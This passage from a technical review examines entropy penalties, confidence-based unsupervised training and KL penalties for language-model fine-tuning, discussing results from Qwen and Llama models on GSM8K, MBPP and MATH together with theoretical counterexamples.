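The difficulty with cross-entropy was known before this counterexample. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the unknown verifier belongs to a known, finite set of candidates, and makes no assumption about who writes the examples. It proves that maximizing the likelihood of the examples, which is the same as minimizing cross-entropy, can fail in two ways in this setting.

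The first failure can occur with only two possible answers, 0 and 1, and two candidate verifiers, a strict one that accepts only 0 and a lenient one that accepts both. If the strict verifier is the real one, every training example has the answer 0. A model that answers 0 on the training questions and 1 on all others fits the examples perfectly, and the lenient verifier accepts all its answers. When most questions are missing from the training data, such a model can be wrong almost all the time.

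The other failure remains when each verifier has only one model, which picks uniformly among the answers that verifier accepts. Suppose a single question has 20 possible answers. The real verifier accepts 11 of them, the other candidate accepts 10, and the only answer both accept is the one in every training example. The wrong verifier's model gives that answer a probability of 1/10, while the real verifier's model gives it 1/11, so maximum likelihood chooses the wrong model, which is correct 10% of the time.

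An entropy penalty doesn't help in either case. In the first, the good and bad models both have zero entropy on the training questions, so the penalty can't distinguish them. In the second, the wrong model has lower entropy (2.30 nats against 2.40), so the penalty favors it. These cases don't contradict the theorem above, because the first has infinitely many support patterns and the source of the examples in the second is not in the class.

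When the author does belong to a small known class of models, plain cross-entropy works. Joshi and colleagues show that if the author is always right, the error is at most 6 ln(2N/δ)/m with probability 1 − δ, where N is the size of the class and m is the number of examples. If the earlier counterexample had a fixed pool of questions, about 42 examples per question would bring the error below 10%. Cross-entropy fails in the counterexample because the pool grows faster than the data.

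Their own method learns about verifiers instead of imitating the author. It keeps a weight for each candidate verifier and gives the answer whose accepting candidates have the most total weight. After seeing the example answer, it removes every candidate that rejects the example and doubles the weight of every candidate that accepts the example but rejects the method's own answer. The total weight never rises, because the candidates accepting the method's answer had at least as much weight as those accepting the example. Each mistake doubles the real verifier's weight, so M mistakes require at least 2^M candidates. With a million candidates, the method makes at most 19 mistakes, however many questions it answers.

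The method is hard to compute because a neural network with a billion 32-bit parameters can represent up to 2 to the power of 32 billion candidate verifiers. Dhanakshirur and colleagues describe it as generally intractable and offer the entropy penalty as an alternative that developers can run.

*PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) proves that with infinitely many candidate rules for which answers are correct, some tasks are impossible to learn from examples by any method. In one case, nearly every candidate accepts answer 1 to all questions, plus either 2 or 3 depending on the question. One exception accepts only 2 and 3. If the examples never include answer 1, they can't reveal whether the exception is the real rule. Asking the verifier about answer 1 once would settle it. No change to a supervised loss can supply that information, but reinforcement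 learning with a verifier gets it by trying answers.

### Results on three benchmarks

Dhanakshirur and colleagues fine-tuned instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Each run made three passes over the data, with one example solution per training problem. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and MBPP contains short Python tasks.

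| | GSM8K | MBPP | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size (parameters) | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
| Training problems | 1,000 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Test problems | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| Training runs per λ | 5 | 5 | 3 |

The next table gives the average percentage of test problems solved with greedy decoding.

| λ | GSM8K | MBPP | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (cross-entropy) | 49.1 | 52.7 | 42.0 |
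| 0.3 | 50.6 | 53.8 | |
| 0.5 | 50.8 | | |
| 0.7 | | 56.6 | |
| 1 | 52.8 | 57.1 | 45.8 |
| 1.5 | | 55.4 | |
| 2 | 53.9 | 54.9 | 44.0 |
| 3 | 55.0 | 53.4 | |
| 4 | 55.4 | | 47.2 |
| 6 | 57.5 | 53.8 | |
| 8 | 58.2 | | 46.7 |

Every penalized setting has a higher average accuracy than cross-entropy. The largest gains are 9.0 points on GSM8K, 4.4 on MBPP and 5.2 on MATH. On GSM8K, accuracy was still rising at the largest λ tested, so the best λ may be larger. On MBPP, it peaked at λ = 1 and was almost back to the starting level by λ = 3.

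The MBPP and MATH gains each amount to about ten more test problems solved out of 200. The reported variation between training runs is usually about one point, but this does not include the chance variation from which problems are in the test set. For a single score near 50% on 200 problems, that adds a standard error of about 3.5 points. Comparing methods on the same problems is more precise, and the gains point the same way on all three benchmarks, so an improvement over cross-entropy is very likely real, though its size is uncertain.

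The researchers also compared values of λ on the same problems they used for the headline results, which biases the result for the best value upward. Averaged over all the values they tried, the gain is 5.1 points on GSM8K, 2.3 on MBPP and 3.9 on MATH. The best λ was 8 on GSM8K, 1 on MBPP and 4 on MATH. A developer who took λ = 6 from GSM8K would have gained only about one point on MBPP. Dhanakshirur and colleagues list the choice of λ as an open problem. Searching for λ takes several training runs, although the penalty adds almost no compute to each one and the paper's title calls it a free correction.

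### Sampling and greedy decoding

The theory concerns the chance that a sampled answer is wrong, so Dhanakshirur and colleagues repeated the tests, sampling from the full vocabulary at a temperature of 0.8. The table shows the best result for each decoding method.

| | Cross-entropy, sampled | Cross-entropy, greedy | Penalty, sampled | Penalty, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 38.3 | 49.1 | 57.3 | 58.2 |
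| MBPP | 42.2 | 52.7 | 52.4 | 57.1 |
| MATH | 37.0 | 42.0 | 46.8 | 47.2 |

Under sampling, the penalty raised accuracy by 19.0, 10.1 and 9.8 points, about twice as much as under greedy decoding. The researchers expected this, because the probability of less likely tokens affects only sampling.

But lowering the temperature also removes probability from those tokens, without any training. On GSM8K, switching the ordinary model from sampling to greedy decoding gains 10.9 of the 19.0 points. On MBPP, the penalized model with sampling does no better than the ordinary model with greedy decoding. Dhanakshirur and colleagues acknowledge that sampling at one fixed temperature can't distinguish a better model from a sharper one, which is one reason their main results use greedy decoding. Changing the temperature never changes which token is most likely, so the gains under greedy decoding must come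 from something else.

### Comparison with the untuned models

Dhanakshirur and colleagues do not report how the models scored before fine-tuning, but other publications do. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) lists the 1.5-billion-parameter model at 73.2% on GSM8K and 63.2% on MBPP, and the 7-billion-parameter model at 75.5% on MATH. Agarwal and colleagues measured the larger model at 74.2% with greedy decoding on MATH-500, the set from which Dhanakshirur and colleagues drew their 200 test problems.

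| | Untuned | Cross-entropy | Best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion parameters | 73.2 | 49.1 | 58.2 |
| MBPP, 1.5 billion parameters | 63.2 | 52.7 | 57.1 |
| MATH, 7 billion parameters | 74.2 | 42.0 | 47.2 |

The prompts, test problems and answer checks differ, so the first column is not strictly comparable with the others. Still, these differences are unlikely to explain a 32-point gap on MATH. Fine-tuning probably made all three models much worse, and the penalty recovered about two fifths of the lost accuracy on GSM8K and MBPP and a sixth on MATH.

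Such damage is plausible. Qwen's developers had already trained these models on their own checked answers in mathematics and code, on about 150,000 pairs of accepted and rejected responses, and then with GRPO. Training on a thousand reference solutions in a different style could easily disrupt behavior that already worked.

A strong penalty could limit the damage by making the model resist its examples. Suppose the example token has probability p and there is one rival token. Adding the gradients of the cross-entropy and the penalty gives a net upward push on the example token's logit of

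(1 − p) × (1 + λ p ln(p / (1 − p)))

The second factor is the amount by which the penalty multiplies the push from cross-entropy. It is always positive for λ below about 3.6. At λ = 8 it is negative for p between about 0.04 and 0.43, so training makes the example token less likely and the model keeps its first choice. At p = 0.9, where the example token is already the model's first choice, the push is about 17 times as strong as with cross-entropy alone.

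If the untuned model is more accurate than the fine-tuned one, keeping more of the untuned model's first choices should improve accuracy, and more so as λ grows. The GSM8K results fit this prediction and the MATH results roughly do, but on MBPP stronger penalties brought accuracy back down to nearly the cross-entropy level instead of up towards the untuned model's. The researchers attribute that decline to oversharpening.

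Developers could test this explanation by training for fewer steps, lowering the learning rate, or adding a KL penalty for diverging from the untuned model. If those changes recovered as much accuracy as the entropy penalty, the gain would have little to do with wrong answers in the support. A better test would start from a base model that fine-tuning improves.

### Other orders of entropy

The theorem requires α to approach zero, so Dhanakshirur and colleagues also trained with Rényi entropies of several orders. They used GSM8K with 200 test problems and three runs per setting, and plain cross-entropy scored 47.2%.

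| Order α | λ = 1 | λ = 3 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.0 | 48.8 | 44.8 |
| 0.25 | 47.3 | 51.3 | 18.8 |
| 0.5 | 54.5 | 57.2 | 57.2 |
| 1 (Shannon) | 55.2 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| 2 | 52.8 | 57.3 | 57.5 |

The Rényi orders closest to the theorem worked worst. At α = 0.25 and λ = 8, accuracy fell to 18.8% in all three runs. The researchers do not know the cause. They checked whether small rounding errors across the vocabulary were responsible, since low orders give the tail more weight, but tokens outside the top 100 contributed only 1.6% of the sum inside the Rényi formula in that setting. At α = 0.1, the gradients were about ten times as large as in the other runs, so the usual gradient clipping shrank the cross-entropy part of each update, which may explain some of the poor scores.

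The three entropy orders tested, from 0.5 to 2, performed equally well within the noise. This is some evidence against the idea that the gain comes from removing wrong answers from the tail of the distribution. Order 0.5 is far more sensitive to the tail than order 2, so it should have had an advantage if the tail mattered most. The results fit better with the gain coming from sharpening the choice among the few most likely tokens, which all three orders do.

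### The answer-only control

If the penalty helps because many answers are correct and the training data contain only one, it should not help when only one answer is correct. Dhanakshirur and colleagues tested this by removing the worked solutions from GSM8K and training the model to output only the final number. They kept the same model, problems, training settings and values of λ.

| λ | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
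|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 11.2 | 11.6 | 12.0 | 12.4 | 12.9 | 12.1 | 11.5 | 7.3 | 5.6 |

The small rise in accuracy up to λ = 2 is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of settings tested, and the researchers do not count it as an effect. At λ = 8, accuracy was half its starting value. The researchers interpret the contrast with the worked solutions as evidence for their proposed mechanism.

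The control is a good idea, and its result matches the theory's prediction for small λ. But removing the worked solutions changes more than the number of acceptable answers. Without intermediate steps, the model's first choice is wrong on almost nine problems in ten, whereas with them each step is easy and the first choice is usually right. A penalty that strengthens the model's first choice would therefore help with worked solutions but not without them, even if the number of acceptable answers had no effect.

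The theory also doesn't explain the sharp fall at high λ, because it predicts neither gain nor harm. According to the push formula, a strong penalty stops the model from learning the correct number when that number's initial probability is below about 0.4. This starts at λ ≈ 3.6 with one rival token and at about 6.4 with two equally likely rivals. Accuracy stayed flat up to λ = 4 and fell at 6, about where the formula would predict.

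A sharper control would keep the worked solutions and vary how many different solutions each problem allows.

### Several attempts per problem

All of these results are for one answer per problem. Dhanakshirur and colleagues leave open whether the penalty still helps when a user can sample several answers and check them. They drew eight samples for each GSM8K problem in the sampling test, so they could have computed pass@8 from the same data.

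The penalty may bring a smaller gain, or a loss, when a model draws several samples per problem. At λ = 8, the penalized GSM8K model scored 57.3% with sampling and 58.2% with greedy decoding, which suggests that its samples seldom differ much from the greedy answer and that extra samples would add little. The ordinary model has a lower pass@1, but its samples vary more.

In the theory of Joshi and colleagues, variety also helps when several attempts are allowed. Their extension to k answers chooses each new answer to satisfy candidate verifiers that reject all the earlier ones. With a million candidate verifiers and seven answers per question, the method makes at most 6 mistakes, compared with 19 with one answer, where a mistake means that all the answers to a question are wrong. An entropy penalty tends to make the model repeat its first answer, which doesn't help if the verifier has already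 rejected it.

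## How can a model improve by lowering its own entropy without labels?

The entropy penalty in the previous section still relied on correct example answers. In 2025 several groups dropped both the examples and the verifier, and trained models only to be more certain of their own outputs. This raised some Qwen models' mathematics scores about as much as GRPO with correct answers did, but it did little for other models. Another group got a large early gain by raising entropy instead, also without any reward.

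Most of the gain on the models with the lowest starting scores probably comes from learning to finish an answer. Increased confidence itself seems to add a few points, but only where a model's confident answers are right more often than its less confident ones.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on confidence

Agarwal and colleagues tested three entropy minimization (EM) methods. EM-FT resembles supervised fine-tuning, but the model trains on one answer per prompt that it sampled itself. Training lowers the token entropies along that answer, whether or not it is correct. EM-RL, which has two versions, is reinforcement learning with confidence as the only reward. EM-INF leaves the weights unchanged and sharpens the next-token distribution during generation.

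| Method | Objective | Update for a sampled answer y |
|---|---|---|
| EM-FT | Minimize Σₜ Hₜ | −Σₜ ∇Hₜ |
| EM-RL-sequence | Maximize the reward ln π(y) | ln π(y) ∇ ln π(y) |
| EM-RL-token | Maximize the reward −Σₜ Hₜ | −(Σₜ Hₜ) ∇ ln π(y) |

Both EM-RL versions subtract a baseline computed from the other answers to the same prompt and add a weak KL penalty for diverging from the original model.

EM-FT and EM-RL-token both use token-level entropy, but they can push a model in opposite directions. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, the model picks evenly among eight continuations, and after B there is only one. The EM-FT update at the first token depends only on that token's probabilities. Because A is more likely, the update raises A's logit by 0.10 times the learning rate. EM-RL-token gives answers starting with A a reward of −2.75 and answers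 starting with B a reward of −0.67, so on average it lowers A's logit by 0.50 times the learning rate. EM-FT makes the model more confident in the tokens it already prefers, while EM-RL-token favours tokens that lead to confident continuations.

Agarwal and colleagues trained models on 60,000 prompts without answers, 35,000 in mathematics and 25,000 in code. The mathematics runs started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the code runs from Eurus-2-7B-SFT, a fine-tuned model from the Qwen2.5 family. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics and two coding benchmarks. RLOO is a reinforcement-learning algorithm similar to GRPO.

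| Training | Labels? | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 24.9 | 22.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Yes | 25.7 | 18.3 |
| GRPO | Yes | 42.1 | 25.4 |
| RLOO | Yes | 43.9 | 27.5 |
| EM-FT | No | 40.2 | 22.8 |
| EM-RL-sequence | No | 41.6 | 26.4 |
| EM-RL-token | No | 42.9 | 27.0 |

EM-RL-token did slightly better than GRPO on both. EM-FT came within two points of GRPO on mathematics with about a thirteenth of the computation. On code, EM-FT gained half a point overall, solving four more of 180 LeetCode problems but doing slightly worse on LiveCodeBench. The researchers stopped all the reinforcement-learning runs early using a validation set. If they scored that set for accuracy, the EM-RL runs used some labels, though only to decide when to stop.

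The same methods barely helped Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its average over the five mathematics benchmarks was 19.6% before training and between 19.9% and 20.5% after the three kinds of entropy minimization, while RLOO with labels raised it to 25.6%. On Minerva, a set of university science problems, all three lowered the model's score by more than three points. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that Llama lacks some of the reasoning behaviors that make Qwen's confidence informative.

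They also tried a task in which the model's confidence has little to do with whether it is right. The model reads 52 statements that a person agreed with in a survey and predicts which new statement fits that person. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 65.9% before training and between 66.0% and 66.3% afterwards. The researchers think the model's confidence on this task reflects general assumptions about people, which are of little use for predicting one individual's views.

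### Lowering entropy while decoding

EM-INF treats the logits at each position as free variables and changes them by gradient descent before the program samples a token:

zᵢ ← zᵢ + ηπᵢ(ln πᵢ + H)

Here η is the step size. The method repeats the update 5 to 15 times and stops once entropy reaches a floor between 0.1 and 0.5 nats, because without the floor the result would be greedy decoding. The updates never change which token is most likely, and they take negligible computation compared with a pass through the network.

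Agarwal and colleagues compared EM-INF with adaptive temperature, a simpler method that lowers the temperature at each position until entropy has fallen by about half. The table shows average accuracy on the same five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Temperature 0.1 | Greedy | Adaptive temperature | EM-INF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 44.2 | 45.1 | 45.3 | 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.5 | 40.8 | 43.3 | 42.0 |
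| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 19.6 | 19.6 | 23.1 | 21.7 |

EM-INF beat greedy decoding by one to two points, but adaptive temperature beat EM-INF on two of the three models. So sharpening the output distribution during decoding seems to help a little, and EM-INF's gradient steps give no consistent further gain.

The most striking result is on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, where EM-INF raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's score on the main problems from 4.6% to 10.7%, above the 9.2% of OpenAI's GPT-4o. There are only 65 main problems, so Qwen went from three solutions to seven, and GPT-4o had six. On the easier subproblems, adaptive temperature did better than EM-INF.

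The researchers think EM-INF helps on SciCode because it can reorder the tokens ranked below the most likely one. The formula makes it doubtful that this reordering helps. The change to a token's logit is proportional to the token's probability, so a moderately unlikely token drops while a very unlikely one hardly moves. Any reordering between them therefore favors the token that the model considered less likely.

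### Rewarding confidence and agreement

*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced RENT, which runs GRPO with the negative average token entropy as the reward. The paper compared RENT with a format reward, which is given for any answer in the required format, correct or not. The table shows averages over four mathematics benchmarks and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

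| Model | Untrained | Format reward | RENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 15.2 | 17.0 | 20.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8 | 40.6 | 43.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 36.3 | 37.9 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 47.7 | 49.9 | 52.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 50.2 | 52.8 | 57.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 53.1 | 57.7 | 60.1 |

RENT beat the format reward in 25 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark. The format reward alone produced between a third and two thirds of each model's gain, so the reward for confidence accounts for the remaining gain of about two to five points.

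RENT trains on the test questions, without their answers, on every benchmark except GSM8K. On GSM8K, which has a separate training set, five of the six models gained about one point or less, and Mistral gained 11. The two strongest models already scored near the top, but Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct started at 74.5% and reached only 74.8%. Much of RENT's advantage may therefore be specific to the questions it trains on. Training on test questions is legitimate when a developer has them in advance, but the resulting gains are weaker evidence of better reasoning in general.

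EMPO, from *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025), minimizes semantic entropy instead of token entropy. Agarwal and colleagues describe its reward as how often an answer's final result appears among the model's samples for that prompt. If five of eight samples end in 12 and three in 15, each answer ending in 12 gets the larger reward. Because the reward depends only on the final result, it does not penalize variety in method and wording as a token-level penalty does.

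EMPO raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on mathematics benchmarks from 33.7% to 51.6% and Qwen2.5-7B's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from 32.1% to 50.1%. Agarwal and colleagues tried a similar majority reward, which scored 40.7% on their mathematics benchmarks, between the scores for EM-FT and EM-RL-sequence. They could not apply it to code because programs have no final answer to count.

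### One question and ten steps

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, trained a model on a single question for ten steps. At each step, the model sampled 64 answers, and the loss was the average token entropy over those answers.

The researchers look for a training question that the model answers correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others. The one they use asks for the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail. Finding such a question takes a verifier, so the method needs labels to choose the question but not to train on it.

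The next table averages four mathematics benchmarks, one of logic puzzles and one of code.

| Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.2 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.3 | 42.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.0 | 33.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 50.3 | 49.8 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, already trained with a verifier | 49.3 | 44.5 |

The 22-point gain on the first model brought it level with models that other groups had trained on thousands of labeled problems. But the gain is smaller for starting models that follow instructions better, and a model that has already had reinforcement learning gets worse.

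Gao and colleagues trained 13,440 models and found that the average mathematics score could differ by a factor of two between random seeds, even with identical settings. They report final results at a training temperature of 0.5 because scores vary more there and the best runs score higher, so the headline score probably comes from an unusually good run.

A model could also gain this way if it had memorized benchmark answers in pretraining and only needed more confidence to repeat them. The ICML 2026 version of *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* tests this with a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained from scratch on data cleared of benchmark problems. One-shot training still brought substantial gains in mathematics, logic and code, so memorization is an unlikely explanation. The gains could still have come from teaching a freshly pretrained model to finish its answers.

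### Raising entropy also worked

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained on the same wind-pressure question, using GRPO with a verifier. When they removed the reward and kept only an entropy bonus, accuracy still rose at first. The table shows accuracy on MATH500 and average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

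| Model | Steps | MATH500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20 | 36.0 → 63.4 | 17.6 → 25.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 10 | 40.8 → 47.8 | 17.5 → 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4 | 51.0 → 57.2 | 22.4 → 25.0 |

With more steps of raising entropy, the small Qwen model's output became random and its accuracy fell to zero, as usually happens with an unchecked entropy bonus. A few steps of either raising or lowering entropy improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same question, but lowering it helped much more.

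Tianle Wang of the City University of Hong Kong reran the experiment on the 1.5-billion-parameter model with the original code and confirmed the effect. MATH500 accuracy rose from 39.8% to 63.8%. Wang then suspected that the extra entropy suited a particular sampling temperature at test time, but at different stages of training the model did better with greedy decoding than at a temperature of 0.6.

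A gain under greedy decoding means that the bonus changed which token came first at some positions, which flattening alone would not do.

### Finishing the answer

Opposite changes can both help if almost any small disturbance repairs the model's fault. Repetition is an obvious candidate for such a fault in the Qwen2.5-Math base models. Wang and colleagues report that about 40% of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers on MATH500 ended in repetition, as did about 20% of the 7-billion-parameter model's. In one example, the untrained model copied out the question and then repeated a stray word without reaching an answer. Only 60% of its MATH500 responses contained the box in which the final answer must appear.

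Wang and colleagues suspect that the gain from entropy alone comes from format fixing. A format reward, with no check of correctness, raised the small model to about 65% on MATH500, close to the 63.4% from entropy alone. Putting the wind-pressure problem in the prompt, with a solution the model had written itself, raised the small model from 36.0% to 59.0% and the larger one from 51.0% to 75.4% without any training. The larger model's score was not far below the 78.8% that Gao and colleagues got from one-shot minimization.

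Most of the untrained model's failed responses never reached the right answer, which fits repetition better than a formatting error such as a missing box. When a second language model judged whether the correct answer appeared anywhere in the response, it scored the untrained model at 35.8%, almost the same as the automatic checker's 36.0%.

Repetition can't fully explain the gains either. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct repeated itself in only about 2% of responses, yet it gained seven points from the entropy bonus, about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B did.

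### Low starting scores

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including the single-example study and three on confidence rewards. They found that most of the papers reported scores for the starting model well below those in Qwen's own releases or in standardized evaluations. In several cases the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when properly tested. Better prompts, answer parsing and sampling settings could therefore give similar gains without training.

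Reported starting scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500 vary widely. Agarwal and colleagues report 43.8%, Wang and colleagues 51.0%, and Gao and colleagues 53.0%, while the standardized evaluation that Chandak and colleagues use gives about 64%. EM-FT's 67.2% is a gain of 23 points over the lowest of these scores but only about three over the highest. The second comparison is not quite fair, because a better test set-up might raise the trained model's score too. A fair comparison would use the same prompts and decoding settings for both models.

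Random rewards can also raise a model's score, which complicates the case for confidence rewards. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a reward of 0 or 1 assigned to each answer at random. Its average score was 52.8%, the same as with the format reward and 2.6 points higher than before this training. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues offer a possible reason. In a test with two equally good actions, GRPO drifted towards whichever one the starting model already favored, but plain REINFORCE did not. GRPO with a meaningless reward may therefore act as a weak form of entropy minimization.

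### Is it only a lower temperature?

As with the penalty on example answers, these methods might do little more than lower the sampling temperature, which needs no training.

Some of the gain does look like the effect of sharpening. Gao and colleagues found that their trained models did best near greedy decoding and got worse as the sampling temperature rose. But sharpening alone accounts for only a small part of the larger gains. In the decoding experiments above, the two sharpening methods beat greedy decoding by at most 3.5 points. RENT raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on MATH500 from 76.2% to 82.3%. Agarwal and colleagues used a different test set-up, but the untrained model scored a similar 74.2% there with greedy decoding.

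RENT's gain of two to five points over the format reward is the best estimate of what confidence itself adds, once the effects of finishing answers, weak baselines and temperature are excluded. One-shot entropy minimization lost half a point on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which suggests that even this gain requires training on more than one question.

### When confidence tracks correctness

Becoming surer helps only if a model becomes surer of the right thing. Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, turn this into a condition. At any point in its reasoning, a model has a probability for each possible final answer. For one more reasoning step, write δ for the fall in the entropy of those answer probabilities, and Δ for the change in the log-probability of a correct answer. The condition is

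E[Δ | δ > 0] > 0

For the model to improve, the steps that make it surer must, on average, also make the correct answer more likely. They prove that a fall in entropy does not guarantee this. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 and two wrong answers 0.3 each, and a mistaken step changes these to 0.1, 0.9 and 0. Entropy falls from 1.09 to 0.33 nats, but the correct answer becomes a quarter as likely.

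Testing the condition at every step would take too much computation, so they used a related measure. For each answer, they computed the correlation, across several points in the reasoning, between answer entropy and −ln of the correct answer's probability. A positive value means that certainty and correctness rise together. They did this for 16 models, six of which are in the table.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH (algebra) |
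|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | −0.32 | −0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instruction-tuned | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.50 | −0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 7B | 0.80 | −0.77 |

Instruction tuning usually raised the correlation, which was lower on hard problems. The base Qwen models did much better than the base Llama and Gemma models on the easier benchmarks, which fits the general finding that entropy minimization works well for Qwen models.

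However, the measure is poor at predicting how much a particular model will improve. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has clearly positive values, but Agarwal and colleagues got almost no improvement from that model. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B has a strongly negative value on MATH, yet RENT raised the instruction-tuned version from 74.4% to 81.0% on MATH500. Part of the reason is that the measure compares points along one answer, while reinforcement learning on confidence compares different answers to the same question and needs the confident ones to be right more often than the less confident ones. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues also studied only associations, leaving open whether changing a model's entropy improves its reasoning.

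Developers could check this second condition before training by sampling several answers to each of a few hundred labeled questions and seeing whether the correct answers have lower entropy. *EDIS* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on Qwen models and found that the average entropies of right and wrong answers largely overlap. Wrong answers were less stable, with 1.7 to 3.6 times as many sudden rises in entropy. In a weighted vote among 16 samples per problem, weighting by average entropy gave the right answer to 50.9% of the problems, while weighting by stability gave 60.6%. Average entropy is thus a poor signal for the comparison that RENT's reward depends on.

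### Hardening confident errors

Minimizing entropy completely makes a model give the same answer to a question every time. Suppose that on 60 of 100 questions the correct answer has a probability of 0.7, and on the other 40 a single wrong answer has a probability of 0.7 and the correct one 0.3. If training makes the model always give its most likely answer, pass@1 rises from 54% to 60%, but pass@8 falls from 98% to 60% because the model can no longer solve the other 40 questions.

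Gao and colleagues found that after step 10 the entropy loss kept falling while mathematics scores, averaged over 16 seeds, started to decline, which they call overconfidence. Reinforcement learning with a verifier improved a model that had already gone through entropy minimization, but entropy minimization after reinforcement learning steadily lowered accuracy. When rewarded training has already removed most of a model's entropy, little uncertainty is left to resolve, and lowering entropy further mostly reinforces the model's remaining mistakes.

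Wang and colleagues came closest to testing this directly when they changed which answer the verifier accepted for their single training question. When it accepted the correct answer, 12.7, the small Qwen model reached 73.4% on MATH500. When it accepted 929725, which the model never guesses, the model received no reward and reached 64.4%. When it accepted 4, a wrong answer that the model sometimes gives, the model reached only 57.0%. Rewarding a mistake the model already makes was therefore worse than giving no reward. A reward for confidence also strengthens a mistake on every question where the model's favorite answer is wrong.

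Prabhudesai and colleagues warn that RENT could fail catastrophically if the model's confidence is badly calibrated, and that using it without safeguards could be dangerous. Unlike a verifier, a confidence reward does not reveal this failure, because it keeps rising as the model becomes more confident in a wrong answer.

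## How do entropy terms compare with other ways to keep outputs varied?

An entropy bonus acts on individual tokens. To preserve variety, developers can also keep a model close to a reference model, limit its updates, reward differences between whole answers, or change only how they sample or prompt. Several of these methods have beaten a plain entropy bonus in direct tests, usually by a few points. However, most of their developers compared them with ordinary GRPO and seldom with one another.

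### A KL penalty towards a reference model

A KL penalty adds μ KL(π‖ρ) to the loss. Here ρ is the next-token distribution of a reference model, usually the model before training, and μ is the weight of the penalty. Writing out the divergence gives

μ KL(π‖ρ) = −μH − μ Σᵢ πᵢ ln ρᵢ

The first term is an entropy bonus with β = μ. The second penalizes the model for choosing tokens that are unlikely under the reference model. The penalty is 0.69μ for a token with ρ = 0.5 and 23μ for one with ρ = 10⁻¹⁰, so the two terms together favor variety only among tokens that the reference model might plausibly write.

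An entropy bonus and a KL penalty lead to different optimal distributions. With an entropy bonus, the optimal probability of a token with expected reward r is proportional to e^(r/β). With a KL penalty, it is proportional to ρe^(r/μ), where ρ is the token's probability under the reference model. In the earlier example, one token leads to a correct answer 10% of the time and no other token ever does. Suppose the reference model gives that token a probability of 0.1, gives one plausible rival 0.899, and spreads the remaining 0.001 over 150,000 tail tokens. At a weight of 0.05, the entropy bonus puts more than 99.9% of the probability on the tail, while the KL penalty leaves 0.06% there. If the KL penalty is too strong, the model returns to its starting point instead of producing gibberish.

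But the penalty also helps preserve the reference model's mistakes. In the same example, the rival that never leads to a correct answer keeps 55% of the probability.

In theory, a KL penalty on whole answers looks close to ideal. Suppose the reference model solves a problem 15% of the time by one method and 5% by another. With a penalty weight of μ = 0.25, the best policy is right 93% of the time and still uses the first method three times as often as the second. An entropy bonus over whole answers would favor whichever method has more possible wordings.

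Cui and colleagues tried several strengths of KL penalty in their reinforcement-learning runs. The penalty kept entropy stable but lowered accuracy.

The way GRPO code usually estimates the divergence may be part of the reason. According to *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025), the usual estimate has a biased gradient and in effect minimizes the opposite divergence, KL(ρ‖π), which penalizes the model for dropping anything the reference model does. In the example with two methods, the best policy would then be right 81% of the time instead of 93%. If Cui and colleagues used this estimate, their sweep may understate what a KL penalty can do.

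### A higher upper clipping bound

GRPO's 20% limits on how far a token's probability can rise or fall mostly block increases for rare tokens. *DAPO* (2025), an open training system, sets the two limits separately and raises only the upper one, usually to 28%. If a token's probability rises by the full limit in each round of sampling, going from 0.01 to 0.5 takes about 22 rounds at 20% and about 16 at 28%.

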